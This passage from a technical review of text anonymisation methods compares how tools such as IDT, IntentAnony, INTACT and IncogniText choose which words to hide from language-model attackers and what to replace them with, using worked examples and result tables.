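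Last-layer attention clearly beat a random ranking and plain gradients, and roughly matched integrated gradients, which take much more computation. But it did best by far on questions whose answer appears in the passage, a task that resembles finding a city the author has named. On film reviews, its lead over random was modest, and the paper's own method did more than twice as well. Judging whether a review is positive usually requires weighing hints scattered through the text, which is closer to inferring a job or an income.

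Cohen-Wang and colleagues offer the strongest reply to the critics. They argue that attention contains the right information but that averaging it hides the fact, because heads do different jobs. In one example, a model reads a report of an American football game and has to find a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attends strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the model's answer, while two others look at apparently unrelated words. Their method, AT2, therefore learns how far to trust each head:

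word score = sum over all heads of (trust in the head × its attention to the word)

To learn the trust values, they deleted random parts of 2,000 texts, 32 times each, and chose the values that best predicted how the deletions affected the model's answer. That took about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of a single run. AT2 matched methods that need many removals for every text, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly.

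*Contribution Weights* (2026) improves the signal without training. An attention weight determines how much of a token's value vector a model uses, but it does not reflect the vector's size or whether its direction is relevant. Contribution weights account for both. In removal tests, they predicted a token's importance better than raw attention did for every model and dataset, no matter how many tokens the researchers removed.

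The dispute is therefore now about which parts of attention are meaningful, rather than whether any are. TRACE's list is probably much better than random, but it uses one of the cruder measures of attention, taken from a model that is neither the editor nor, in most of the tests, the attacker. AT2 would be a natural replacement, with trust values learned from an attacker's guesses about people. One can also learn which spans matter from records of past attacks, without looking inside a model.

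### Sparing the words that matter for another purpose

An editor needs more than a leakage score to decide whether a word is worth keeping. "Lovely" in a review may hint at the writer's sex, but it also conveys that the product was good. In *IDT*, Faustini, Tonni and colleagues (2025) score every word for both leakage and usefulness. They train one classifier to predict the private attribute and another to predict something useful, such as the star rating, and compute integrated gradients for each.

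IDT then takes the words that push the first classifier towards its answer and crosses out any that do the same for the second. Suppose a review's words have these scores:

| Word | Score for sex | Score for rating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| sister | 0.6 | −0.1 | May change |
| lovely | 0.3 | 0.5 | Keep |
| flowers | 0.2 | 0 | May change |
| condition | −0.1 | 0.2 | Keep |

For each word that may change, IDT looks up words with similar meanings. It then tries random combinations of replacements, starting with one at a time. Each replacement must be the same part of speech as the original. IDT keeps the version that its own privacy classifier gets wrong with the most confidence. A separate attacker then tries once to predict the private attribute from that version. The rewrite succeeds if the attacker is wrong and the useful prediction hasn't changed. The test includes only texts for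 which both predictions were right before the rewrite.

The table gives the success rates. The last two columns are for IDT without its usefulness scores and for IDT against an attacker built on GPT-2 instead of RoBERTa, the type of model that supplied the scores.

| Hidden attribute and texts | IDT | GPT-4o mini rewrite | IDT, leakage score only | IDT, GPT-2 attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, Trustpilot reviews | 61.7% | 45.9% | 60.7% | 39.5% |
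| Sex, Trustpilot reviews | 45.4% | 16.8% | 43.1% | 26.2% |
| Age group, Trustpilot reviews | 43.5% | 38.4% | 43.0% | 37.6% |
| Native language, learners' essays | 44.9% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Old or modern style, Shakespeare | 68.1% | 52.1% | 54.8% | 40.2% |

IDT beat a plain request to GPT-4o mini in four of the five tests and changed far fewer words, between 5% and 10% in the reviews and essays. The usefulness scores made little difference in most tests. Changing a few words usually doesn't alter a review's rating, and IDT preserved the rating in over 99% of cases with or without these scores. They mattered for Shakespeare, where the task to preserve was identifying which of 17 plays a line came from. Without them, the share of lines still assigned to the same play fell from 85.3% to 75.7%.

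Success dropped sharply against the GPT-2 attacker in three of the tests, which suggests that many of the chosen words mattered mainly for one type of model. Faustini and colleagues caution that such scores give only a rough idea of which words stand out.

IDT also tends to mislead the attacker when it should leave the attacker uncertain. If an attribute has two values, an attacker who is always wrong has learned as much as one who is always right, because anyone who knows the method can reverse the answer. When ChatGPT guessed the country from IDT's reviews, it was right 6.1% of the time, well below the 20% expected by chance for five equally common countries, so the rewritten texts apparently pointed to the wrong countries. The paper doesn't test an adaptive attacker, which might learn to exploit this. On native language, ChatGPT scored 21.0% after rewriting and 19.3% on the original test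 set, so IDT gave no visible protection.

The replacements can also be false. In "The flowers my sister received were presented beautifully", IDT changed "sister" to "wife", and the classifier went from 97% confident that the writer was a woman to 99% confident that the writer was a man. The usefulness score protects only the use it was trained on, so the rating was preserved but the review now mentions a wife who may not exist. The change works only because the classifier treats having a wife as a sign of being a man. Elsewhere, the company Parcel Hero became "parcel entertainer". In one essay, IDT replaced the letter "s" inside other words, which turned "customer" into "cucomestomer". Human raters could still tell good reviews from bad ones 96% of the time, but gave IDT's reviews 3.80 out of 5 for grammar and fluency, compared with 4.16 for the originals.

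### Sparing what the author meant to share

IntentAnony, the system in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (January 2026), tries to preserve a person's own purpose in writing a comment, which is rarely to help a classifier predict a rating. It uses a language model to collect the evidence for each private attribute and decide which pieces the writer needs, rather than computing two numbers for each word.

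The model first rates how strongly the text expresses each of five intents: self-expression, social interaction, professional showcase, information sharing and sensitive disclosure. It then infers the private attributes and writes out the evidence for each, with quotations, much as TRACE does. Next, it gives every attribute an exposure budget, which limits how precisely the text may reveal it. Someone advertising professional skills needs to reveal an occupation but probably not a marital status. Finally, the model edits only the quoted evidence, preferably replacing a phrase with a vaguer one of similar length. The ordinary adversarial method uses 2.8 times as many tokens because it repeats its steps in a loop, which this method does not do.

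The paper contradicts itself about how strict the budget levels are. Its main text describes them as increasingly strict, from L0, which allows minimal changes, through L3 to a complete ban. In the prompt that runs the method, L0 is "fully general" and L3 is "fine-grained", so L0 is stricter than L3. When a text has several intents, the formula takes the lowest level. The paper calls this conservative, but for L0 to L3 that is true only under the prompt's definition. A system rebuilt from the main text would apply the least strict level.

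Both methods used DeepSeek-V3.2, as did the attacks on their output and the assessment of its utility. The table uses the paper's name for the first test set, PersonalReddit, but the paper describes the set as question-and-answer pairs, which fits the public synthetic conversations better than the private Reddit profiles.

| Test set and method | Attacker's accuracy | Meaning | BLEU | Average utility |
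|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalReddit, original | 65.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PersonalReddit, adversarial loop | 36.5% | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| PersonalReddit, IntentAnony | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| SynthPAI, original | 60.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SynthPAI, adversarial loop | 33.4% | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| SynthPAI, IntentAnony | 41.0% | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

On the first set, IntentAnony kept much more of the text for about the same protection. On SynthPAI, its protection was 7.6 points lower than the loop's. A good part of that difference comes from occupation, which the attacker guessed 33.8% of the time after IntentAnony and 12.7% after the loop. The paper still ranks IntentAnony first on both sets because it ranks methods by relative gain, in which the higher utility outweighs the lost protection. The utility average includes BLEU and ROUGE, and the editing prompt includes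 an instruction to keep both high. IntentAnony also scores higher on meaning, which is better evidence than that average.

Ten people rated 100 texts from each set on a scale from 1 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the two methods almost equally for privacy, with 7.50 for the loop and 7.48 for IntentAnony. They rated IntentAnony higher for keeping the meaning and intent (7.53 against 6.74) and for sounding natural and socially acceptable (7.96 against 6.82). The privacy ratings are only impressions, and people are poor judges of what a model can infer.

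In one example, a man in Oslo recommends weekend outings with homemade sandwiches ("brown cheese is a must!"), a picnic in Frogner Park and a trip to the Viking Ship Museum, his first since university. Both methods replaced the city, the park and the museum with general terms. The loop also changed "brown cheese" to "cheese" and "I'd say" to "one might say", and cut "together" from the closing advice to "go learn something new together". IntentAnony wrote "our favorite cheese" and kept the closing advice. Its version sounds more like a person talking, but "our" and "together" hint at a partner, and the man is married.

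The test texts suited the method because the researchers removed every text whose intent was unclear or only weakly expressed, which left 458 authors in one set and 205 in the other. Models don't always recognise even clear intents. The overlap between the models' lists of intents and human labels averaged 0.70 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, where 1 would mean identical lists. A mistake at this stage can lead the system to keep a detail that the author never meant to share.

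## Choosing a set of words when clues repeat or combine

Removal scores can mislead an editor when clues repeat or combine. If two clues each reveal the city, as each sentence of the iPhone comment revealed the writer's age, both score zero because removing either one leaves the other. If two clues reveal the city only together, removing either one is enough, but both may score highly, so a tool that removes every high-scoring word cuts more than it has to.

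### Four clues to one city

This invented comment has clues of both kinds:

> Ran up Arthur's Seat, then nearly fell over when the castle fired its gun. Rents in the capital are silly. Why does nobody abroad take my Scottish banknotes?

Arthur's Seat is a hill in Edinburgh, and the gun is the one at Edinburgh Castle, so either clue is enough to identify the city. "Scottish" and "capital" together also identify Edinburgh, although "capital" alone suggests London and "Scottish" alone leaves several cities possible.

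The table gives invented chances, in percent, that an attacker guesses Edinburgh when different clues remain in the text.

| Clues left | "Capital" and "Scottish" | "Scottish" only | "Capital" only | Neither word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and gun | 99 | 98 | 97 | 96 |
| Hill only | 99 | 98 | 97 | 96 |
| Gun only | 99 | 98 | 97 | 96 |
| Neither hill nor gun | 95 | 20 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose the writer will accept up to a 25% chance that the attacker succeeds. Removing only "Scottish" from the full text lowers that chance by two points, and removing only "capital" lowers it by one. Removing only the hill or only the gun doesn't lower it. A top-K choice, which removes the K highest-scoring clues, therefore starts with the wrong ones, "Scottish" and "capital". Removing those two (K = 2) leaves the attacker's chance at 96%. It stays at 96% with K = 3, because either the hill or the gun remains.

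Greedy removal recalculates the scores after each cut. It removes "Scottish" first and "capital" second, because cutting the hill or the gun alone still makes no difference. It then has to remove both the hill and the gun, so it deletes all four clues.

The best set has three clues: the hill, the gun and either "capital" or "Scottish". No set of two is enough. A second pass would fix the greedy result here by putting back each deleted clue in turn and keeping it in the text if the attacker still failed. This would restore "Scottish" and leave the attacker at 20%.

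TRACE also selects the top K words, with K fixed in advance. Its attention scores don't depend on deleting words, so they might rank the hill and the gun highly. However, a list of single words can't show that an editor may keep either "capital" or "Scottish", but not both.

### The cheapest safe set

The general problem is to find the cheapest set of edits after which no remaining combination of clues identifies the person or reveals the protected fact. In the example, the smallest revealing combinations are the hill, the gun, and "capital" with "Scottish". A set of deletions works if it includes at least one clue from each. Papadopoulou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Text Sanitization with Explicit Measures of Privacy Risk*, state the problem in this form:

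minimise the total information content of the masked items, so that every risky combination has at least one masked item

Information content is again −log p, which measures how surprising an item is given the rest of the text. If "capital" scores 2 and "Scottish" scores 5, the solution that loses the least information masks "capital". Even a greedy method does well in the example once it has the list of risky combinations. It deletes a clue to break one combination, crosses that combination off the list and continues, stopping after three deletions.

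Getting the list takes a lot of computation, though. Each added clue doubles the number of versions to test, because every existing version can either keep the new clue or drop it. Four clues give 16 versions, 20 give 1,048,576 and 30 give more than a billion. At one second per attack, testing every version would take 12 days for 20 clues and 34 years for 30.

Even with the complete list, it is hard to choose the set of words whose removal does the least damage to the text. This is the hitting set problem, which Richard Karp showed in 1972 to be NP-hard, which means that a quick method for every case would also give quick methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. It stays NP-hard even if no combination has more than two clues. However, NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and ordinary documents may be much easier. Papadopoulou and colleagues give the problem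 to a free solver from Google.

To find the risky combinations, the researchers applied the web-search test described earlier to groups of items as well as single ones. For example, a search for "Germany" and "minister" returned pages naming Annalena Baerbock, then the foreign minister. A document with 100 items has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, far too many to look up. The researchers therefore ran the searches for 20 court judgments and trained a model to predict the outcome for the rest.

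On the Text Anonymization Benchmark, these predicted searches hid 40% of the quasi-identifiers with a precision of 0.82. Masking everything the recogniser found hid 94% with a precision of 0.44. After training on annotated judgments, the search-based method hid 78%, but a classifier that imitated the annotators did better on both measures, hiding 89% with a precision of 0.79. The solver can also lose points for breaking up a combination by masking "capital" instead of "Scottish", just as annotators lose points when they disagree.

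The method also depends on when someone runs the searches. The researchers ran theirs in June 2022, and the same two words would probably lead to a different minister now. The method also assumes that a safe text stays safe as more words are removed, which isn't always true with language models. In the comment about neon windbreakers, an edit that removed clues moved GPT-4's guess back towards the writer's real age.

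### Databases and web pages as the attacker's knowledge

*Efficient techniques for document sanitization* (Chakaravarthy, Gupta and colleagues, 2008) describes ERASE, an early system for choosing sets of words that uses a database instead of web searches. ERASE was designed to give different readers different versions of a document, depending on what each is allowed to know. The database lists entities, such as people or diseases, along with the terms related to each one, called its context. Someone marks the entities to protect, and ERASE removes the fewest terms needed to ensure that no group of the remaining terms points to a single protected entity.

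The survey *Anonymisation Models for Text Data* (Lison, Pilán and colleagues, 2021) describes a condition that follows from this idea, called K-safety. A document about a protected entity is K-safe if its terms also belong to the contexts of at least K − 1 other entities. An attacker who matches the terms against the database then has K candidates, and a 1/K chance of picking the right one.

Chakaravarthy and colleagues demonstrated ERASE with a database of 2,645 diseases, 550 of them protected. The test document was part of a doctor's reply to a patient with weight loss, insomnia, sweating, fatigue, digestive problems and headaches. Hundreds of diseases cause sweating, but sweating, weight loss and fatigue together pointed to HIV. One of the three terms had to be removed, and ERASE removed "sweating". They also built a faster search that may remove more terms than necessary, but report that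 its results were similar in practice.

All this protects only against an attacker who knows no more than the database contains. If the HIV entry omits a telling symptom, that symptom can stay in the text and reveal the diagnosis. Lison and colleagues consider complete contexts unfeasible outside narrow fields such as a fixed list of diseases. The 1/K figure also holds only if the attacker has no reason to prefer one candidate. If five diseases fit the remaining symptoms but 90% of patients with those symptoms have the same one, an attacker who guesses that disease will be right 90% of the time, not 20%.

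Sánchez and Batet use the web as the database. Their mutual information score, which separated the castle's gun from the bike, belongs to a privacy model that Sánchez and Batet (2014), in *C-sanitized*, define for groups of terms as well as single ones. A term or group T has to go if

mutual information of T and the protected entity ≥ information content of the entity / α

where α is a strictness setting of 1 or more. With p for the share of web pages that mention the entity, the rule is equivalent to

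share of pages containing T that also mention the entity ≥ p^(1 − 1/α)

If 1% of pages mention Edinburgh, the limit is 100% at α = 1, about 22% at α = 1.5 and 10% at α = 2. In the earlier hypothetical example, 80% of pages about a castle's gun mention Edinburgh. That is below the limit at α = 1, so the gun could stay.

That helps explain the test results. Sánchez and Batet ran the method on six Wikipedia articles, including those on HIV, New York and Catholicism, and compared the terms it flagged with those marked by one human expert. The method flagged 4% to 17% of the expert's terms at α = 1, 60% to 100% at α = 1.5, and 80% to 100% at α = 2. At α = 2, however, only 57% of the terms it flagged in the New York article were ones the expert had marked.

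The definition covers groups of terms, but the algorithm in this test scored each term separately. Sánchez and Batet describe finding the best choice for groups as NP-hard and propose a higher α as a substitute that takes less computation. Suppose, for the Edinburgh comment, that 20% of pages with "Scottish" mention Edinburgh, 5% of pages with "capital" do, and 95% of pages with both do. At α = 1.5 each word passes separately, so both stay and the pair reveals the city. At α = 2 "Scottish" exceeds the limit and is removed, but so is every harmless word with the same score, even if no other word in the text combines with it to reveal the city. Sánchez and Batet later acknowledge practical limits in flexibility, efficiency and accuracy, and propose a more flexible version in *Toward sensitive document release with privacy guarantees* (2017).

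Web pages are also a poor guide to what a colleague or relative knows. *Detecting privacy leaks using corpus-based association rules* (Chow, Golle and Staddon, 2008) searches a company's private documents as well as the web for words that occur together. An internal project name may appear nowhere online but still identify the project's manager to colleagues. Neither collection would help against a neighbour who knows things from observation, such as who runs up the hill every morning.

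### Masking until a model fails

*Unsupervised Text Deidentification* (Morris, Chiu and colleagues, 2022) uses a trained model to find which combinations of words identify someone. The model matches the opening of a Wikipedia biography to one of 728,321 profiles, taken from the fact boxes beside the articles. The researchers try to mask as few words as possible while keeping the right person out of the model's top K matches. They call finding the smallest set of words intractable, so they choose words greedily. They mask the word whose removal most lowers the right person's probability, run the model again and repeat.

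Greedy removal can handle repeated clues if it rescores after each step and each deletion makes some difference. In a biography of the English sculptor Tim Tolkien, the method masked "English", but "Cradley Heath, West Midlands" still placed him in England. After the method masked that too, the model's best guess was a sculptor from Zimbabwe. In a female fencer's biography, it masked both "She" and "women's", and the model chose a man.

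The table gives the results for 1,000 biographies. A person counts as re-identified if any of several attackers picks the right profile.

| Method | Words masked | People re-identified |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0% | 99.6% |
| Mask all named entities | 27.3% | 79.7% |
| Mask all words found in the profile | 32.1% | 31.9% |
| Greedy removal, mildest of three settings | 24.2% | 22.8% |
| Greedy removal, middle setting | 35.9% | 4.4% |
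| Greedy removal, strictest setting | 43.5% | 0.0% |

These attacking models are tiny by current standards, so the rates are only of historical interest. The comparison between methods is more useful. Greedy removal gave better protection than masking names and hid fewer words.

Morris and colleagues also tried beam search, which keeps several promising sets at each step instead of one. With four sets, it masked 15.0% of words and left 78.1% of people re-identifiable, compared with 15.5% and 78.9% for greedy removal, but took more than three times as long. Greedy removal may therefore lose little on texts like these. However, beam search also builds its sets one word at a time, so it could easily miss the best set in the Edinburgh example too.

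Changing the attacker made a much bigger difference. When the researchers masked words only until the first model's top guess was wrong, a second model with a different text encoder still identified 60.5% of the people. A higher K helps because it pushes the right person further down the first model's list, so another model can rank that person somewhat higher and still guess wrong.

The number of blanks in a masked text can itself be a clue. One masked biography describes a Canadian ice hockey player "for the" followed by three blanks. The player's team was the Chicago Black Hawks. Most teams in the league have two-word names, so a reader can rule those teams out by counting the blanks. Merging neighbouring blanks into one would hide the count.

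The protection also applies only relative to the profiles in the collection. If the collection contains many Canadian hockey players from the 1930s, the sport and decade can stay in the text, but an attacker with a shorter list of suspects may be able to identify the person from those details alone. And a fact that the profiles don't record, such as a nickname or an illness, doesn't directly affect which words the model chooses to remove, even if the attacker knows that fact.

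### Phrases that lead back to the original

An attacker who can search the original documents, such as the court judgments in the Text Anonymization Benchmark, may not need to know anything about the person. In *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, Lison and Anderson (2025) treat this search as a set problem in which the clues are phrases. They assume the attacker has the whole collection, here 13,759 European court judgments, and searches it for phrases left in the edited document.

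Their method has three steps:

1. Build an index that lists, for every run of up to seven words, the judgments that contain it.
2. Take the phrases in an edited judgment, alone and in combinations of up to three, and find those that occur together in only one original.
3. Have a small language model, Qwen3-4B, reword the phrases responsible, then check again and repeat until none is left.

The test on 252 judgments directly measures how much combinations of clues matter. The figures are the shares of identifying phrases that still led back to the original after rewriting.

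| Method | Single phrases | Combinations of up to three |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to rewrite everything | 59.7% | 69.5% |
| Reword phrases that are unique alone | 0.1% | 43.2% |
| Reword phrases that are unique alone or together | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The method that considered phrases one at a time looked almost perfect until the attacker combined phrases. Checking combinations raised the average time per judgment from 15.5 to 52.6 seconds and required more editing.

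Some of that editing may be unnecessary, because the method always rewords the shortest phrase in a risky combination instead of looking for the set of phrases that needs the least rewording overall. If ten risky pairs share one long phrase, rewording that phrase would break up all ten, but the method may reword ten short phrases instead.

Lison and Anderson report that the rewritten judgments stay close to the originals in meaning, with an embedding similarity of 0.96. But in their own example, the rewrite changes a conviction for "battery and robbery" to "assault and theft", although robbery involves force or the threat of it and theft need not. It also turns a prisoner whom the authorities considered "particularly depraved" into one who "showed extreme insensitivity". A legal researcher could draw false conclusions from either change.

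The search covers only exact wording. Lison and Anderson concede that an attacker could compare meanings instead, but argue that preventing this would generally distort a document too much for it to be useful. The threshold is also low, because a phrase passes if two judgments contain it. An attacker who knows the year of the case may be able to rule out one of the two.

### Starting from the most private version

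Another approach is to set a required level of usefulness and search for the most private version that meets it. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) does this for messages to chatbots, which often contain personal details the chatbot doesn't need. The method can keep, generalise or remove each sensitive span, so a message with ten spans has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible versions.

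The method first tests each span alone. If removing it and generalising it both spoil the chatbot's answer, the method leaves the span unchanged. The main search then starts with the most private version of everything else and restores detail one step at a time, trying more private versions first and stopping at the first that gets a good enough answer. For open-ended requests, GPT-4o compares the new answer with the answer to the original message. For medical and legal multiple-choice questions, the chatbot has to choose correctly five times.

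Starting from the most private version of a message works well when details repeat. If the message gives the same necessary fact in two places, removing either one alone does no harm, so both pass the first test. The main search then starts without both, gets a bad answer and restores only as much as it needs.

How much sensitive text a user can remove depends on the chatbot. In real open-ended messages, GPT-5 did not need 85.7% of the sensitive spans at all and needed only 5.7% in full. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, needed 69.7% in full. Zhou and colleagues also asked models to choose directly, without a search, whether to remove, generalise or keep each span. The models tended to generalise spans that they could have removed, and so revealed more than necessary.

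In the search, a small model trained to judge which of two versions is more private decides the order, without using an attacker. The model agreed with human judgments on 71% of pairs. Such a model might well prefer a version of the Edinburgh comment without the hill to one with both the hill and the gun, although the attacker is right 99% of the time in either case. Zhou and colleagues used attackers only after the search, to test how much of the hidden text the attackers could recover from the message alone. But a chatbot's operator may also have the user's earlier messages, one of which may name the city.

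The method also sets no minimum level of privacy. If no shortened version gets a good enough answer, it sends the original message. If the user asks what a flat costs in their own city, any version that gets a useful answer will probably have to reveal the city.

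## What to put in place of the chosen words

After choosing which words to hide, an editor must decide what to put in their place. The replacements affect how much an attacker can recover and how much information the reader loses, and they can make the text false.

The writer of the sentence "I still jump when the castle fires its gun at lunch" wants to hide that they live in Edinburgh. The table shows one possible result of each of five treatments.

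| Treatment | Result | What an attacker can recover | What the reader loses | Still true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | I still jump at lunch. | Nothing about the city | The reason for jumping | Not really |
| Masking | I still jump when the [PLACE] fires its [OBJECT] at lunch. | Perhaps Edinburgh | The castle, the gun and some fluency | Yes |
| Generalisation | I still jump when there's a loud noise at lunch. | Very little | The castle and the gun | Yes |
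| False value | I still jump when they fire the cannon on the Janiculum at noon. | Rome, which is wrong | The truth, without noticing | No |
| Free rephrasing | Even now, the lunchtime shot from the fortress makes me flinch. | Edinburgh | The writer's own phrasing | Yes |

Deletion hides the city, but the remaining sentence is grammatical and means something else, with no sign that words are missing. The labels in the masked version show where words were removed. However, that version still contains "fires" and "at lunch", which could help a reader identify the city because few places fire anything at lunch.

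How well generalisation protects the writer depends on how vague the new phrase is. "I still jump when a landmark makes a loud noise at lunch" would also be true, but it might narrow the location to the few cities with a daily gun. The false value, a hill in Rome where a cannon goes off at noon, misleads all readers as well as the attacker. The rephrased sentence changes nearly every word but still reveals the city. Another rephrasing might have dropped the clue, so the protection depends on what the model happens to keep.

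An editor can also mix treatments. *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (2026) combines substitution, rewriting, generalisation and removal, and uses removal for details that replacement or rewriting can't handle.

### Filling the blanks back in

Masking text protects a person only if an attacker can't guess the missing words. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, built an attacker that tries to fill in every blank, one at a time. It searches a collection of background documents for those that resemble the masked text. For each blank, it picks out the most relevant passages and has a language model guess the missing words.

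On court judgments from the Text Anonymization Benchmark, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model without background documents recovered the exact wording of fewer than 1% of the blanks. About a quarter of the words it guessed appeared in the original span, so it often got part of a date or description right. When it was given legal summaries and reports, plus three machine-written articles for each case, exact matches rose to 11% and the share of matching words to 47%. A smaller model trained for the task recovered 66% of the blanks exactly, but only when its documents included the unmasked judgment.

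The researchers also tested whether refilling the blanks helps identify the person. A ranking model ranked the names from 127 cases. With the blanks left empty, the right name was in its top ten 28% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. After Mistral refilled the blanks from the background documents, this rose to 33%, or six more people. So most of the information the ranking model could use was in the text around the blanks. The judgments are public, though, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

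### Vaguer words that are still true

A generalisation can be too precise to protect anyone or too vague to be useful. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues, 2024) presents INTACT, a two-stage method for finding the right level of detail, which starts from spans that a person or a detector has already marked.

In the first stage, a language model reads the sentence around one span and lists five replacements, from most specific to vaguest. Each should be true of the original but broader, so synonyms don't qualify. For "Catholic", the list begins with "Christian", includes "monotheist" and ends with "believer in a particular faith".

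In the second stage, the same model acts as the attacker. It reads the whole edited document with one candidate in place and makes five guesses at the original span. A candidate fails if any guess shares a significant word with the original. For named entities, four matching letters in a row are enough, so "Turkey" counts as a correct guess for "Turkish". INTACT keeps the most specific candidate that passes. If the model can guess "Catholic" from "Christian" but not from "monotheist", INTACT uses "monotheist". If all five candidates fail, it uses a label such as ORG 2.

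Names and case numbers get numbered labels from the start, so the reader can see when two paragraphs are about the same person. Dates in standard formats follow fixed rules, so "3 August 2003" may become "August 2003".

The researchers ran INTACT on the spans annotators had marked in the court judgments. It used the most specific candidate for 53% of the spans and the label for about 22%. The table compares several treatments of the same spans in 127 judgments.

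| Replacement | Meaning kept | Same grouping | People re-identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | 77.7% | 30.2% | 11.0% |
| Category label | 84.8% | 64.2% | 13.4% |
| Presidio with invented values | 85.8% | 66.0% | 11.8% |
| Generalisation model by Dou and colleagues | 88.4% | 58.7% | 15.0% |
| INTACT with Mistral 7B | 88.5% | 80.0% | 12.6% |
| INTACT with Llama 3.1 8B | 88.7% | 86.6% | 13.4% |
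| Mistral's vaguest candidate every time | 88.5% | 57.7% | 13.4% |
| Mistral's most specific candidate every time | 91.3% | 89.9% | 14.2% |

"Meaning kept" compares each span with its replacement and gives more weight to informative spans. For "Same grouping", a program sorts the judgments into four groups by content before and after editing, and the score measures how closely the two groupings match. The last column gives the share of people whom a small trained classifier identified correctly.

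INTACT preserved the grouping much better than labels or deletion did. Always using the vaguest candidate did worse than using labels, probably because a long, vague phrase disturbs the text more than a short label does.

The privacy column is weak evidence. Each person accounts for 0.8 points, so the safest and riskiest treatments differ by only five people. On the full set of 1,268 judgments, always using the most specific candidate raised re-identification by 2.2 points over deletion. The increase could be small because generalising adds little privacy risk, or because the attacker is bad at using specific candidates. A modern language model might infer far more from "Christian".

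People judged 93.2% of INTACT's replacements truthful, compared with 95.2% for the model by Dou and colleagues and 19.7% for Presidio. In this test, GPT-3.5 invented a value for each of Presidio's category labels, and it turned Turkish, Polish and British applicants into Brazilian, Canadian and Mexican ones. INTACT more often failed by choosing a replacement that was true but no vaguer than the original, which happened 15.2% of the time. For example, its five candidates for "unemployed" included "jobless", "out of work" and "without employment".

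INTACT also tests only one span at a time, so it can miss combinations of spans that are revealing together. The method is slow because every candidate needs its own attack on the whole document. Generating the candidates for the 127 judgments took about three hours on one graphics card, and the attacks took 15 to 20 times as long.

### One instruction for every mention

A long record may mention the same detail in several places and in different words, and the most precise replacement determines how much protection the detail gets. If an editor changes a date to "this spring" in one paragraph and "early March" in another, the reader still learns that it was early March.

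Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Privasis*, deal with this in a procedure for creating training data:

1. Split the record at natural breaks into chunks of at most 512 characters.
2. Choose the details to hide, with a preference for sensitive ones, and randomly label each "drop" or "abstract".
3. Find every chunk that mentions a given detail. If the label is "abstract", have a model read those chunks together and write a single instruction, such as to change the date to "in the coming months".
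4. Apply the same instruction to each of those chunks, then put the record back together.

The instruction can ask for different degrees of vagueness. "March 3rd, 2024" might become "early March", "this spring" or "recently".

Kim and colleagues applied the procedure to invented medical, legal, financial and other records, and used 37,000 of the results to train small models. The user tells a trained model, in ordinary language, what to drop, what to make vaguer and, if necessary, what to keep.

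A record passes the test only if every chosen detail is hidden and every fact on a separate list is still there. A detail leaks if it appears word for word, if an evaluator model guesses it exactly, or if the model's guess from the edited record is at least as close to the truth as its guess from the original.

The four-billion-parameter model succeeded on 72.5% of records in the easier of two test sets, compared with 70.3% for OpenAI's o3 and 70.1% for GPT-5. On the harder set, it succeeded on 12.4%, compared with 13.1% for GPT-5.

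The small model led on the easier set because it was better at preserving the information that didn't need to be hidden. It kept every listed fact in 98.7% of records, compared with 92.7% for GPT-5. It was slightly worse at hiding details, with no leak in 72.8% of records, compared with 73.9% for GPT-5 and 74.6% for o3. The easier set also contains only records that the training procedure had handled perfectly, which probably favours a model trained on that procedure's output.

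Most of the leaks had little to do with the choice of replacement. In about two thirds of those from the small model and from GPT-5, the detail was still in the text word for word. GPT-5 hid 90% of the individual details, but a record fails if even one mention is missed, and about a quarter of its records had at least one leak.

### False values

The simplest way to use false values is to swap each identifying detail for an invented one of the same kind. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) prompts a model running on the organisation's own computers to do this word by word, so that "John Doe" might become "David Smith". The result reads like ordinary text, whereas Pilán and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees a page full of labels knows there is something to look for.

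Recovering the original from such a substitute is hard. *SurrogateShield* (2026) gave Claude messages with substituted details and told it to recover the real ones. Claude recovered none in a trial of 100 queries, which is unsurprising, since "David Smith" contains no trace of "John Doe". But the result doesn't show whether the rest of a message still reveals its writer's job or city.

*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) uses false values to defend against attribute inference. It picks a wrong value for the attribute, such as low income for someone with a middle income, and rewrites the clues to suggest that value. It follows the adversarial loop, but the editing model may add new clues, and the rounds stop as soon as the attacker guesses wrong.

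On the 525 synthetic conversations, attack accuracy fell from 71.2% to 7.2%, compared with 43.2% for the researchers' version of the ordinary loop. On 196 real Reddit posts in which people disclosed something about themselves, it fell from 73.0% to 12.8%, compared with 40.8% for the loop.

The false value accounts for most of this. The table shows attack accuracy on the synthetic conversations for four editing models, with and without a false value to aim for. All other settings are the same, and the attacker is always Phi-3-small, a Microsoft model from 2024.

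| Editing model | No false value | False value |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | 36.0% | 9.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 38.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.4% | 13.0% |

Also giving Phi-3-small the true value it had to hide lowered the attack's accuracy from 9.5% to the headline 7.2%. But in that test the same model edited the text, decided when to stop and carried out the final attack. With the other three editors, the best-known version of the method left accuracy at 13.5% to 15.4%, which is a fairer estimate. All these figures come from a small attack model that is now old.

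As with IDT, an attacker who knows the method may be able to reverse a wrong guess. IncogniText cut accuracy on sex by at least 90%, so the attacker was right at most 10% of the time on a question with two possible answers. Frikha and colleagues warn that if someone publishes many texts, each with a randomly chosen false value, the true value may stand out because it never appears.

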